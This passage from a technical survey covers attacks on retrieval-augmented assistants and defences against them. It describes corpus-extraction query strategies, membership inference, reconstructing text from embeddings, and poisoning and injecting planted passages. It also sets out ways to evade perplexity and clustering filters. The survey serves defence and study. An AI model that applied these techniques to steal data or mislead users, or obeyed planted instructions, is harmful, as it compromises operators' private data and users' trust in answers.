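| Sample of 1,000 documents | RAGThief | IKEA | RAGCrawler | Questions RAGCrawler needed for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on COVID-19 | 10% | 18% | 49% | 4,040 |
| Scientific papers | 5% | 50% | 65% | 1,163 |
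| Health and nutrition texts | 9% | 52% | 77% | 595 |
| Medical dialogues | 15% | 64% | 76% | 568 |

Running the attacker's own language model cost between $0.33 and $0.53 per corpus, in addition to whatever the assistant's operator charges for questions.

The small size of the samples helped the attacker. Each question retrieves ten documents, so 1,000 questions return 10,000 documents, counting repeats, from a corpus of only 1,000. The full COVID-19 collection has 171,300 documents, so the same number of questions could cover at most 5.8% of it. A small specialist corpus is therefore far more exposed to this attack than a large archive.

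Coverage also counts a document as exposed even if the answer used only one sentence of it. Yao and colleagues therefore built substitute assistants from the stolen answers. Those based on RAGCrawler answered 38% to 53% of the test questions and refused the rest. On the scientific papers, IKEA had covered about half the corpus, but its substitute answered fewer than 2% of the questions. A competitor would need more than high coverage to replace the original service.

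### Comparing the attacks

It is hard to tell which attack is strongest because studies use different budgets, corpora and measures. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, tested six attacks under the same conditions. Xu and colleagues list this benchmark as KE-Bench. Its retrieval score is the number of distinct target documents retrieved divided by the number of all documents retrieved, counting repeats. If 200 questions retrieve 1,000 documents, including 250 distinct target documents, the score is 25% regardless of the corpus's size.

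| How the attack chooses its questions | No defence | With a minimum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| DGEA: away from text already extracted | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| Towards random points in the embedding space | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| CopyBreak: alternately new topics and continuations | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA: ordinary questions on the subject | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| Random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |

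DGEA's careful planning brought little advantage over random points. DGEA also works well only if the attacker uses the same embedding model as the assistant. IKEA ranked fourth without a defence but first when the search used a threshold to reject weak matches, because its questions resemble those of normal users. Its score rose, probably because the threshold removed repeated weak matches from the total. A threshold of 0.5 or more stopped nearly all the attacks, but the search then missed many documents that honest users needed.

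Other defences had the same difficulty with ordinary-looking questions. A classifier that rejects suspicious requests stopped most attacks but not IKEA. In tests by Yao and colleagues, a similar detector flagged only 1.07% of RAGCrawler's questions. In the same tests, rewriting each question before the search raised RAGCrawler's average coverage with Llama from 69% to 74%. RAGThief's rose from 15% to 58%, because the rewriting removed the suspicious wording that had limited it.

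*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks on newer models, with 200 questions each. It measured the number of leaked chunks as a share of the most that the questions could have retrieved without any repeats. The highest share, 88.3%, came from the *Pirates of the RAG* attack on Enron emails with Gemini 3 Flash. With DeepSeek-V3, the same attack reached only 6.8%.

In one study, leakage was roughly the amount of new text the questions retrieved multiplied by how often the model reproduced it. With GPT-5.1 and the Enron emails, the IKEA attack's questions retrieved 58.9% of the maximum, and 27.0% of them triggered a leak. The product is 15.9%, close to the measured leakage of 15.4%. The *Pirates of the RAG* attack reached 83.2% with the same model. Models that follow instructions better tended to leak more.

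IKEA's figure is low partly because leakage was scored with a measure that can miss paraphrases. It counts a chunk as leaked only if the answer shares enough of the chunk's wording.

### Finding out whether a document is present

Membership inference means working out whether a document is in the corpus, and it can succeed even if the assistant quotes nothing. Suppose an attacker has a copy of a patient's discharge letter and wants to know whether it is in a clinic's corpus. He asks the assistant about a detail that appears only in that letter. If the letter is there, its embedding is probably among the closest to the question, so the search returns it and the assistant gives the right detail. If it is absent, the assistant will probably answer vaguely or say that it doesn't know.

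Xu and colleagues describe several versions of this attack. In some, the attacker asks questions whose answers depend on whether the document is present, while S²MIA compares the assistant's text with the document. Both methods can give the wrong result if another document contains the same fact or if the model learned it in training. An attacker can reduce these errors by first testing documents that are certainly absent.

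Revealing only that a person's data is in the corpus can cause harm when everyone in it has something sensitive in common, such as treatment at an addiction clinic or involvement in an internal investigation. The same method can also help users. S-RAG, for example, lets them check whether an assistant has taken in their personal data.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk. Suppose half the tested documents are in the corpus, and an attack identifies one in ten of the patients whose records are there with certainty and guesses in every other case. The attack is right only 52.5% of the time, but a tenth of those patients have lost their privacy.

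Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of documents in the corpus that the attacker identifies as present, and the false-positive rate is the share of absent documents that he identifies as present. Suppose he tests letters about 10,000 people, 100 of whom are patients.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Patients found | People wrongly named | Share of accusations that are right |
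|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 30% | 1% | 30 | 99 | 23% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 20 | about 10 | 67% |

The last attack finds the fewest patients but is the only one whose results an attacker could mostly trust.

*Riddle Me This!* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that uses about 30 natural questions to check whether a document is in the corpus. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified roughly twice as many of the documents present as earlier attacks did, for less than $0.02 per document. An attacker who already suspects that a particular record exists therefore needs far fewer questions than one who wants to copy the corpus.

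### Rebuilding text from its vector

An embedding can hold enough information to identify a short text. If a vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, each token carries at most 15 bits, so a text of 32 tokens carries at most 480. A vector of 768 numbers with 32 bits each has room for 24,576 bits. Much of that capacity is unusable in practice, but the text needs less than 2% of it.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed how to recover the text. They trained a model to guess a text from its vector, embedded the guess, and compared the result with the stolen vector. A second model used the difference to correct the guess, and the program repeated this step up to 50 times. With φ as the embedding model and *e* as the stolen vector, the aim is to find

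$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{x}\,\cos(\varphi(x),e)$$

Suppose an attacker has stolen the vector of chunk A in the train fare example, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the program's first guess, "Employees must report travel costs within a month", has the vector (0.58, 0.8, 0.15). The similarity is about 0.99, so the guess has the right subject, but the program keeps adjusting the wording. The attacker needs access to the same embedding model but not to the assistant.

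The method exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts from the embeddings of one open model. With an OpenAI model, it exactly recovered about 61% of 32-token texts but only 8% of 128-token texts. Typical chunks are even longer, so an attacker is unlikely to recover a whole chunk word for word. But an inexact reconstruction can contain the most sensitive parts. In short excerpts from clinical notes, the method recovered 89% of patients' full names, although it reproduced only about a quarter of the excerpts exactly.

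In one of their tests, adding a small amount of random noise to the vectors reduced search quality by only about 2% but cut reconstruction quality to about 13% of its previous value. An attacker who prepares for the noise may do better. *ALGEN*, by Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), examined several defences against another inversion attack and found none effective.

*ALGEN* also needed less training data than earlier attacks, which required a very large number of texts with their vectors. It reached its best results with about 1,000. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translated vectors from an unknown model into those of a known one without any matching pairs. The translations preserved enough information to infer sensitive facts about the documents, though this is less than a full reconstruction. An operator therefore can't rely on keeping the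 embedding model secret here either.

Operators should protect stored vectors as strictly as the text, with the same access rules, encryption and deletion dates. This matters mainly when a company keeps the text on its own servers but sends the vectors to an outside service, or deletes a document but keeps its vectors for statistics. An ordinary vector store keeps the text of each chunk next to its vector, so a thief can read the text without reconstructing it.

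### Limiting the number of questions

Limiting how many questions a user can ask also limits how much of the corpus she can extract. If she may ask *N* questions and each retrieves *k* chunks, she can reach at most *Nk* different chunks. At 100 questions a day and five chunks per question, copying a corpus of 100,000 chunks takes at least 200 days. With 20 accounts, it takes at least ten days, so the limit works best where accounts are expensive or tied to a verified person. It also affects honest users with a lot of work to do.

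Retrieving fewer chunks per question also lowers the maximum amount of text that can be recovered. On the COVID-19 texts, RAGCrawler covered about 28% of the sample with five documents per question and over 60% with twenty. Zeng and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they increased the number of documents from one to four, but they counted text in the answers, and their models often repeated only one of the retrieved documents.

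Neither measure gives much protection against targeted questions. A limit of 100 questions a day still allows three membership tests of 30 questions each, and a single answer may reveal a diagnosis.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about any one document, whatever he asks. The system adds randomness so that its answers have nearly the same probabilities with and without that document. Formally, a method *M* satisfies (*ε*, *δ*)-differential privacy if, for any two corpora *D* and *D′* that differ in one document and every set *S* of possible outputs,

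$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The privacy budget *ε* limits how much the probabilities may differ, and *δ* is a small allowance for exceptions. The guarantee limits membership inference because an attack's true-positive rate can't exceed *e*^*ε* times its false-positive rate, plus *δ*.

Each answer uses part of the budget. In the simplest calculation, *n* answers that each use *ε* use *nε* in total. The table assumes that each answer uses 0.1, the false-positive rate is 1%, and *δ* is practically zero.

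| Questions | Total budget | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 30 | 3 | 20% |
| 50 | 5 | 100% (no protection from the formula) |

More precise calculations give better limits for a long series of questions, but the protection still weakens with each question. The operator eventually has to stop answering, add more noise, or accept a weaker guarantee. Several attackers can also pool their answers, so a separate budget for each account doesn't solve the problem. If a patient has ten records, a guarantee for each record protects her much less than it protects a patient with only one.

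The more basic limitation of differential privacy is that the assistant can't rely on any single document. Suppose only the handbook contains the 30-day deadline, and without the handbook the assistant would say "30 days" with a probability of 2%. At a privacy budget of 0.1, the handbook may raise this to no more than about 2.2%, so the assistant would still rarely give the correct deadline. Differential privacy suits questions that many documents answer together, such as which side effects patients commonly report. An operator can apply the guarantee only to patient records and exclude the handbook.

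One implementation divides the retrieved documents among several copies of the model, has the copies vote on each next token, and adds noise to the votes. Xu and colleagues list DPVoteRAG and other methods that add randomness to tokens, names, the search or the generated text. The guarantee covers only what the method randomises, so noise on names alone doesn't hide an unusual medical history.

### Synthetic corpora

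DP-SynRAG avoids using more of the privacy budget on every question by generating a synthetic corpus once with differential privacy. The assistant searches this corpus instead of the original documents. Further questions use none of the budget, because they reveal nothing that isn't already in the synthetic texts. Xu and colleagues also list SEAL-Tag, which tracks what a series of answers reveals in combination.

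SAGE, the method from *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (2024), also replaces the corpus with rewritten texts. In KE-Bench, it limited the reproduction of stored content better than the three other defences compared, but the answers were still on average 53.1% similar in meaning to the original content. Rewriting meant to preserve the content will also preserve some facts that an operator may want to hide.

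Qi, Sahu and colleagues tested SAGE only on their two smallest corpora because of its cost. They estimate that rewriting 112,000 medical dialogues would cost about $217 and take over ten days, while rewriting 517,000 Enron emails would cost about $6,100. A company can afford that once, but it also has to rewrite each document that changes. Rewriting a rule can also lose its exact wording.

### Encrypted search

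Encryption can keep the vectors from whoever runs the vector store. Some methods let the server compare vectors without decrypting them, at the price of much more computation. Others, such as ppRAG, use encryption that preserves distances, so that an ordinary search still works. The simplest version multiplies every vector by a secret rotation *R*, which leaves the similarity unchanged:

$$(Rq)\cdot(Rd)=q\cdot d$$

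Rotation preserves the distances that the search relies on, but this also helps an attacker. In a space with 768 dimensions, an attacker who knows the original and rotated vectors of 768 suitable texts can calculate *R* and undo the rotation for the whole store. The results of Jha, Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker might not need these pairs, because a rotated store resembles the output of an unknown embedding model, but their experiments did not test encrypted vectors. Stronger schemes add noise or hide the distances, which makes the search less accurate or slower.

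No form of encrypted search protects against someone who extracts text by asking questions, because the assistant has to decrypt the retrieved chunks before the model can read them, and it answers in plain text.

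## Can harmful passages be detected before they do damage?

Limiting questions or encrypting vectors doesn't stop anyone from adding a false document to the corpus. An operator can check for such documents when the software loads them, when the search returns them, before the model answers, and after someone reports a wrong answer. Later checks can use more information. The software has only the document at loading, but at retrieval it also has the question and the competing passages. After a report, the operator knows which answer was wrong, but the damage may already have happened.

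### Checks when a document enters the corpus

The simplest check is to look at where a document comes from. The ingestion software can hold files from unknown senders until an employee approves them, and store the author, source and date with every chunk. It can also store a hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches the text if anyone alters it. Two of the four studies that Xu and colleagues place at this stage deal with such records of origin, called provenance. D-RAG spreads control over provenance and access across several parties, and Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptography to link an answer to its evidence.

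A valid signature on the supplier's email proves that the supplier sent it, but not that its ten-day deadline is correct. A false sales report shared by a colleague would also pass a check of who sent it. Records of origin are still useful because they let other checks apply stricter rules to a stranger's text than to the handbook.

Another check looks for text that a parser extracts but a reader can't see, such as white letters on a white page. Software can turn the page into an image, run text recognition on it, and compare the result with the extracted text. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes attacks that use quirks of parsing and display to get invisible text through ingestion. None of the four studies at this stage looks for hidden text, based on how Xu and colleagues describe them. Such a check would raise false alarms, because web pages contain invisible text for good reasons,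 including image descriptions for blind users.

Removing duplicate passages is easy but achieves little. The PoisonedRAG attack plants five passages per question, and in the original tests its success rate on Natural Questions stayed at 97% after identical texts were deleted. A language model had written each passage separately, so no two were identical.

### Unusual wording

Text that an attacker has optimised for the search can look like a jumble of words. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is

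$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A filter rejects chunks above a chosen value.

This did not work against PoisonedRAG. Any threshold that caught most of the planted passages also rejected a large share of the clean ones. GPT-4 had written the persuasive part of each passage, and in the simpler version of the attack, the part meant to get the passage retrieved was the user's question, so both parts were ordinary English. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, also found considerable overlap between clean and malicious texts, although an earlier study had reported a clear difference.

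The tokens that Chang and colleagues optimised raised a document's perplexity above that of clean documents. The researchers then repeated the malicious text within the document, which brought its perplexity below that of clean documents without weakening the attack. Repetition works because a model easily predicts words it has just read. Suppose a text has a perplexity of 200 and the model predicts a second copy of it with a perplexity of 2. The two copies together have a perplexity of √(200 × 2), or 20. A filter that scores each sentence separately might catch this trick, but Cui and Liu point to newer attacks that generate fluent text from the start.

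Other measures rely on a small change to stop a planted text from working. Rephrasing the question before the search lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%. In tests by Chang and colleagues, rephrasing slightly lowered the retrieval rate at first, but optimising the planted text for several phrasings at once brought the rate back to its original level, and sometimes above it. Masking random tokens in the documents had almost no effect, since a few surviving tokens were often enough.

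*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes RAGuard, a filter that combines differences in perplexity with the similarity between texts. In the paper's own comparison on Natural Questions, it did much better than rephrasing or removing duplicates.

### Passages that are too alike or too different

An attacker who plants five passages for the same question usually produces five similar texts. TrustRAG therefore divides the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings and removes a cluster whose members are suspiciously similar. It compares the passages' wording before removing any, so that it doesn't discard clean passages along with a single bad one. The model then generates information about the question without using the passages, compares it with the remaining passages, and chooses the more reliable source. The table shows how often PoisonedRAG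 succeeded on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Planted passages per question | No defence | Clustering only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering works well against several planted passages but poorly against one, which has nothing to form a cluster with. Zhou and colleagues deliberately leave that case to the second step, which depends on what the model learned in training. Without retrieval, Llama answered 70% of these questions correctly, but only 38% of those in HotpotQA, which require several facts. On HotpotQA, a single planted passage still succeeded 18% of the time against both steps. A model that was not trained on the company's travel rules would have even less to compare the passages with.

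Clustering also removed useful text. On a clean corpus, it lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 71% to 65%, although the full method raised it to 82%. Answers took about twice as long. Zhou and colleagues also tried planted passages that varied in content, reasoning and style, which succeeded at most 9% of the time with another model. This test was closer to an adaptive attack, but they did not optimise the passages against the filter.

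*SeCon-RAG* (2025) relies on the same assumption and removes documents that lie too close to the centre of their cluster. This might also remove legitimate documents that are nearly identical, such as twelve monthly editions of the same company form.

GRADA, a method from Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, looks for the opposite sign. A planted passage often resembles the question closely but has little in common with the genuine passages. In one measurement, genuine documents had an average similarity of 0.82 to each other, while planted ones had only 0.35 to genuine ones. GRADA retrieves ten documents and links each pair *i* and *j* with the weight

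$$w_{ij}=\max\bigl(s_{ij}-\alpha\,(s_{iq}+s_{jq}),\,0\bigr)$$

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between the two documents, *s*ᵢq and *s*ⱼq are their similarities to the question, and *α* is 0.4. If two handbook passages have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and each has a similarity of 0.7 to the question, their link has a weight of 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.4, or 0.24. A planted passage with a similarity of 0.9 to the question and 0.6 to one of these handbook passages gets 0.6 − 0.4 × 1.6, which is negative, so the link disappears. The program then ranks the documents with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages by their links, and gives the model the top five.

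The table gives results for GPT-3.5-Turbo with one PoisonedRAG passage per question. Accuracy is for a corpus without planted text.

| Questions | Attack success, no defence | With GRADA | Accuracy, no defence | With GRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 55.7% | 3.0% | 58.6% | 62.0% |
| MS-MARCO | 46.5% | 8.5% | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| HotpotQA | 59.0% | 10.0% | 64.3% | 50.0% |

The loss on HotpotQA probably occurs because questions that need several facts require documents that differ from each other, and GRADA ranks some of these documents too low. The method adds only about 0.05 seconds per question, but it assumes that planted passages are a minority of those retrieved. Zheng and colleagues tested it against four existing attacks, none designed to evade it. An attacker who expects GRADA could imitate the genuine documents more closely.

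### Embedded instructions and the model's activations

A classifier can check the retrieved text for instructions before the model answers. Cui and Liu describe Instruct-Detector, which uses signals from a language model to find hidden instructions and discards the documents that contain them. It can also split a document repeatedly to cut out only the malicious part. PIGuard deals with false alarms caused by trigger words. For example, a classifier that reacts to words alone would reject a security guide that quotes a typical injection as a warning.

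These classifiers can't find a lie that contains no instruction, so the screening in the CorruptRAG tests missed most of the false statements. They can also miss an instruction worded as a request to a human reader, as in EchoLeak.

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, examined the answering model's activations, the internal vectors it computes while reading. They recorded the vectors of the last input token in every layer, for prompts that led to a correct answer and prompts that led to the attacker's answer. A small neural network then learned to place examples of the same kind close together. For an example *a*, another of the same kind *p* and one of the other kind *n*, training minimises

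$$L=\max\bigl(\mathrm{dist}(a,p)-\mathrm{dist}(a,n)+m,\;0\bigr)$$

The loss is zero when *n* is at least the margin *m* farther from *a* than *p* is. A new case gets the label of the nearest labelled example. The last input token comes before the first word of the answer, so an application could in principle withhold a suspicious answer before the user sees any of it.

With Llama3-8B, the method detected 97.3% to 98.6% of poisoned answers on three sets of questions and wrongly flagged 0.9% to 1.7% of correct ones. In one setting with an older model, the false alarm rate reached 7.5%. The detection rate stayed at 97% or higher with just one planted passage, so the method doesn't have TrustRAG's difficulty with single passages.

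Its results still have a narrow basis. The detector had to distinguish correct answers from answers chosen by an attacker, so the tests don't show how it would treat an accidental error from an outdated file. The activations might also partly reflect a conflict between the passage and what the model learned in training, which a false travel deadline may not cause. Tan and colleagues tested three existing attack methods, none designed to evade the detector, on models with at most 13 billion parameters. A company that uses a commercial model through an interface usually can't see its activations, although the provider could run the detector.

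### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

When an employee reports that the assistant gave her the wrong deadline, the operator has to find the passage responsible. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents RAGForensics, which starts from the question and the wrong answer. It retrieves the passages most likely to be responsible, identifies those that caused the error, and retrieves again without them. It repeats this until the top *k* contains no poisoned passages, because removing one can move another into the top *k*. Checking the whole corpus instead would take too much computation and produce more false alarms.

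Cui and Liu's system, RAGCharacter, traces the error to a span of characters inside a chunk. It logs the exact passages that entered each prompt. After a complaint, it masks a suspicious span, runs the same prompt again, and checks whether the wrong answer disappears. If a 500-word email contains one sentence with the false deadline, masking that sentence changes the answer from ten days to 30, while masking the greeting has no effect. The method requires no access to the model's internals, so it also works with commercial models.

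Cui and Liu tested it with five kinds of poisoning attack and six language models, and report that it had the best balance in their benchmark between finding the responsible text and avoiding flagging harmless text. Greater precision lets the operator keep the useful part of a chunk. But the operator also has to check neighbouring chunks, because overlapping chunks can contain the same sentence.

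Masking can fail if two passages make the same false claim, because the answer may stay the same when only one is hidden. The method also needs the right log entries and a user who notices the error. If a planted passage makes the assistant omit one unfavourable fact, the user may never notice.

### A false document can look like a good one

An attacker could plant the sentence "Staff must submit travel claims within ten days of the journey," which differs from the handbook's rule by one number. It has normal perplexity, contains no instruction to the assistant, and forms no cluster because there is only one copy. GRADA would find it closely related to the handbook passage, and that similarity would count in the false sentence's favor. It is also fluent and relevant, as search results should be.

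Newer attacks produce text that fits the corpus, while many defences are designed to detect abnormal text. Xu and colleagues call this a "signal mismatch". A detector could compare claims instead of style. RAGShield, for example, checks numbers across sources and over time, and is one of the few defences whose developers tested it against attackers who knew about it. Such a check could detect that one passage says 10 days and another says 30, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which is right.

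A filter can also remove a correct passage. Suppose the company has just shortened its deadline from 60 days to 30, and one new notice contradicts ten outdated files. The old files share much of their wording, so a method that favors passages that agree with each other may keep them and remove the notice. A clustering filter might instead remove the old files because they are so similar. The system would then give the right answer, even though the filter didn't check which deadline was current.

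Xu and colleagues recommend that defences rely more on provenance, a passage's behaviour across many questions, and its causal influence. Provenance would resolve the conflict here through the personnel department's name and yesterday's date on the new notice. Behaviour across questions could expose an email like the one in EchoLeak, which the search returned for many unrelated topics. Causal influence needs more care, because the correct rule in a handbook changes the answer as much as a false one does.

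### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let *π* be the share of chunks that are malicious, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The probability that a flagged chunk is malicious is

$$\Pr[\text{malicious}\mid\text{flagged}]=\frac{t\pi}{t\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a corpus of 100,000 chunks contains one malicious chunk, and the detector catches 99% of malicious chunks.

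| False-alarm rate | Clean chunks flagged | Probability that a flagged chunk is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 1% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 9% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector flags about 1,000 clean chunks for each malicious one. If an employee needs two minutes to check a chunk, reviewing them takes more than 33 hours. Automatically deleting every flagged chunk avoids this work but removes 1% of the company's clean chunks, possibly including the only copy of a rule.

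*RevPRAG* reports its rates per answer instead of per chunk, so the calculation has to start from the share of poisoned answers. If ten of 10,000 answers a day are poisoned, a detector with a 98% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate finds nearly all ten and wrongly flags about 100 others. A large company could review that many, but they are too many to withhold automatically if each one matters to an employee.

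Benchmarks hide this problem because attacks are more common in them than in real use. A test set in which half the examples are malicious can show whether a detector works, but not what share of its alarms will be correct when a company uses it.

### How to use a detector

A detector is more useful when the operator applies it only to the riskiest sources. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 chunks come from outside the company and the malicious one is among them. Checking only those chunks produces about ten false alarms instead of 1,000, and an employee can review those ten in 20 minutes. The operator would then need another way to find malicious files from insiders.

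Detection also makes attacks take more effort. GRADA reduced the success rate of one simple injection attack on Natural Questions from 98% to 2%, so an attacker could no longer rely on it. But the extra effort may be small. Repeating a passage to get past a perplexity filter takes almost no work, and an attacker can test different wordings in advance against any publicly available detector.

An alarm can be useful even when it comes too late to protect the first user. The operator can quarantine the passage, look for other documents from the same source, and correct the answers it influenced. Quarantine is safer than immediate deletion because it preserves the evidence and lets the operator restore the document if it turns out to be genuine. But a passage that triggers no alarm may still be malicious, and a 98% detection rate on known attacks does not limit how often new ones will succeed.

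## Which protections hold whatever the model does?

Some protections work even if the model repeats every planted claim and obeys every planted instruction, because ordinary code limits how far one passage can change the answer or what the assistant can do. Permission filters work this way, since a model can't reveal a chunk that never entered its context window. Unlike detectors, these protections don't have to recognise an attack to stop it, but each depends on assumptions, such as that most passages are genuine or that someone has labelled the sources correctly.

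### Answering from each passage separately

In a shared context window, one planted passage can change how the model uses all the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, which prevents this. The model answers the question once for each passage, without seeing the rest, and the system then combines the answers. A planted passage can spoil the answer based on it, but not the answers based on other passages.

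The 2020 design of Lewis and colleagues also processed passages one at a time, but it weighted each passage by its similarity to the question, and an attacker can raise that similarity. RobustRAG instead gives every passage the same weight.

The method is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where a program only has to count votes. Suppose seven of ten retrieved passages support the right answer, one supports a wrong answer, and two don't help, so the model abstains on them. In the worst case, each planted passage replaces a correct one and adds a vote for the same wrong answer.

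| Planted passages | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

With two planted passages the right answer still wins, but with three there is a tie and the guarantee ends. In general, let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the votes that the leading answer and the runner-up get from the remaining genuine passages, and let *k*′ be the number of planted ones. The leading answer is certain to win if

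$$v_1-v_2>k'$$

The guarantee holds for two planted passages, because 5 − 1 = 4 is greater than 2, but not for three, because 4 − 1 = 3 is not greater than 3. The wording of the planted passages doesn't matter, because each has only one vote. The guarantee therefore also holds against an attacker who knows the method, the model and the question.

Free-form answers are harder to count, because "within 30 days" and "you have 30 days" are different texts with the same meaning. RobustRAG has two ways to combine them. In the keyword version, a program counts how many answers contain each keyword and drops the rare keywords. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing any passage. In the decoding version, the system adds up the next-token probabilities that the model computes from each passage. Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, one planted passage can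 narrow the gap between two tokens by at most 1.

### How much RobustRAG can certify

Certified accuracy is the share of test questions for which the answer provably stays correct, whatever the attacker writes in a stated number of passages. Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten passages from Google Search, one of them planted. With two 7-billion-parameter models, RobustRAG certified 69% to 71% of answers on RQA-MC, which is multiple choice, and 31% to 38% on RQA, where the model writes a short answer. The table shows the results for Llama-2, with a range where several versions of the method apply.

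| Test | Plain RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RQA-MC | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RQA | 61% | 61–64% | 31–34% |
| Natural Questions | 57% | 53–56% | 31–36% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2–70.6 | 38.8–46.4 |

Each set had only 100 questions, or 50 for the biographies, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The largest loss on short answers was seven points, for the decoding version with Mistral on RQA. Reading the passages in groups of three removed this loss but lowered certified accuracy, because one planted passage can then spoil a whole group. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as plain RAG.

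Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, and actual attacks often do less damage than it allows. On RQA, the keyword version with Mistral had a certified accuracy of 38%, but it answered 72% of the questions correctly under each of the two attacks tested. Plain RAG fell to 5% and 16%. For the questions without a certificate, nobody knows whether a better attack would succeed. Calculating a certificate requires clean passages and the correct answer, so an operator can do it for a test set but can't tell an employee whether the answer to a new question is certified.

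The guarantee weakens as the number of planted passages grows, and it disappears when five of the ten are malicious. PoisonedRAG planted five passages per question, so an operator would still need to keep most of them out of the search results.

RobustRAG also offers little protection when only one document contains the answer. Suppose the handbook is the only source for the 30-day deadline, and the model abstains on the other nine passages. One planted email with a deadline of ten days then makes the vote 1 to 1. With the settings for short answers, the keyword version keeps every keyword that appears in at least 20% of the answers given or in at least three answers. Both "30 days" and "ten days" therefore pass, and the model has to choose between them. A fixed minimum of two answers would remove both.

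Questions that need facts from several passages are a problem too, since no single passage supports the whole answer. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting them into simpler questions.

The vote protects only the answer. If the model can call tools while it reads a passage, an instruction in that passage can trigger a tool call before the vote. The model therefore can't have access to tools during the separate readings.

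### Removing documents that contradict the majority

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole documents instead of keywords. The main model again answers from each document separately. A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and a program finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are equally large, the program chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents. The main model then reads the chosen documents together and writes the final answer.

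For 20 documents, the program checks about a million groups, which takes milliseconds. For larger sets, the method draws small samples of documents and compares the answers each sample produces.

The table compares the methods when each uses GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, one of which may contain a prompt injection. The RobustRAG results are for its keyword version. The figures are accuracy in percent for Natural Questions and a score out of 100 for biographies.

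| Method | Questions, no attack | Injection ranked first | Injection ranked last | Biographies, no attack | Injection ranked first | Injection ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG performs almost as well as undefended RAG when there is no attack. It does much better on biographies than the keyword-based defense, because a list of keywords omits most of the information a long text needs. But its guarantee is weaker. The theorem assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and that the contradiction checker makes few mistakes. Under these conditions, the probability that a malicious document remains falls exponentially as the number of documents grows.

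The second assumption is demanding. With *m* genuine documents, the probability that the checker reports a false contradiction between two of them must be less than 1/(2*m*). For ten documents, two of them planted, the limit is about 6%, and for 50 documents, ten of them planted, it is 1.25%. The checker that Shen and colleagues used was right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% of the time on a deliberately difficult one. These tests don't measure exactly the errors that the theorem limits, but they make it doubtful that its conditions hold in practice.

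The chosen documents also share one context window at the end. An attacker who knows the method could try to write a document that agrees with the others when the model reads it alone but changes the answer when the model reads them together. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a malicious document usually produces a contradictory answer.

The two teams disagree about whether a document's rank indicates its reliability. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent decades making it hard for spam to reach the top results, while Xiang and colleagues treat rank as something the attacker can manipulate. For a company's corpus, it is safer to assume that an attacker can manipulate rank, because the search may rank chunks by similarity alone. In the train fare example, the planted passage came first with a similarity of 0.98, so preferring higher ranks would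 have helped the attacker.

### Labels that follow the data

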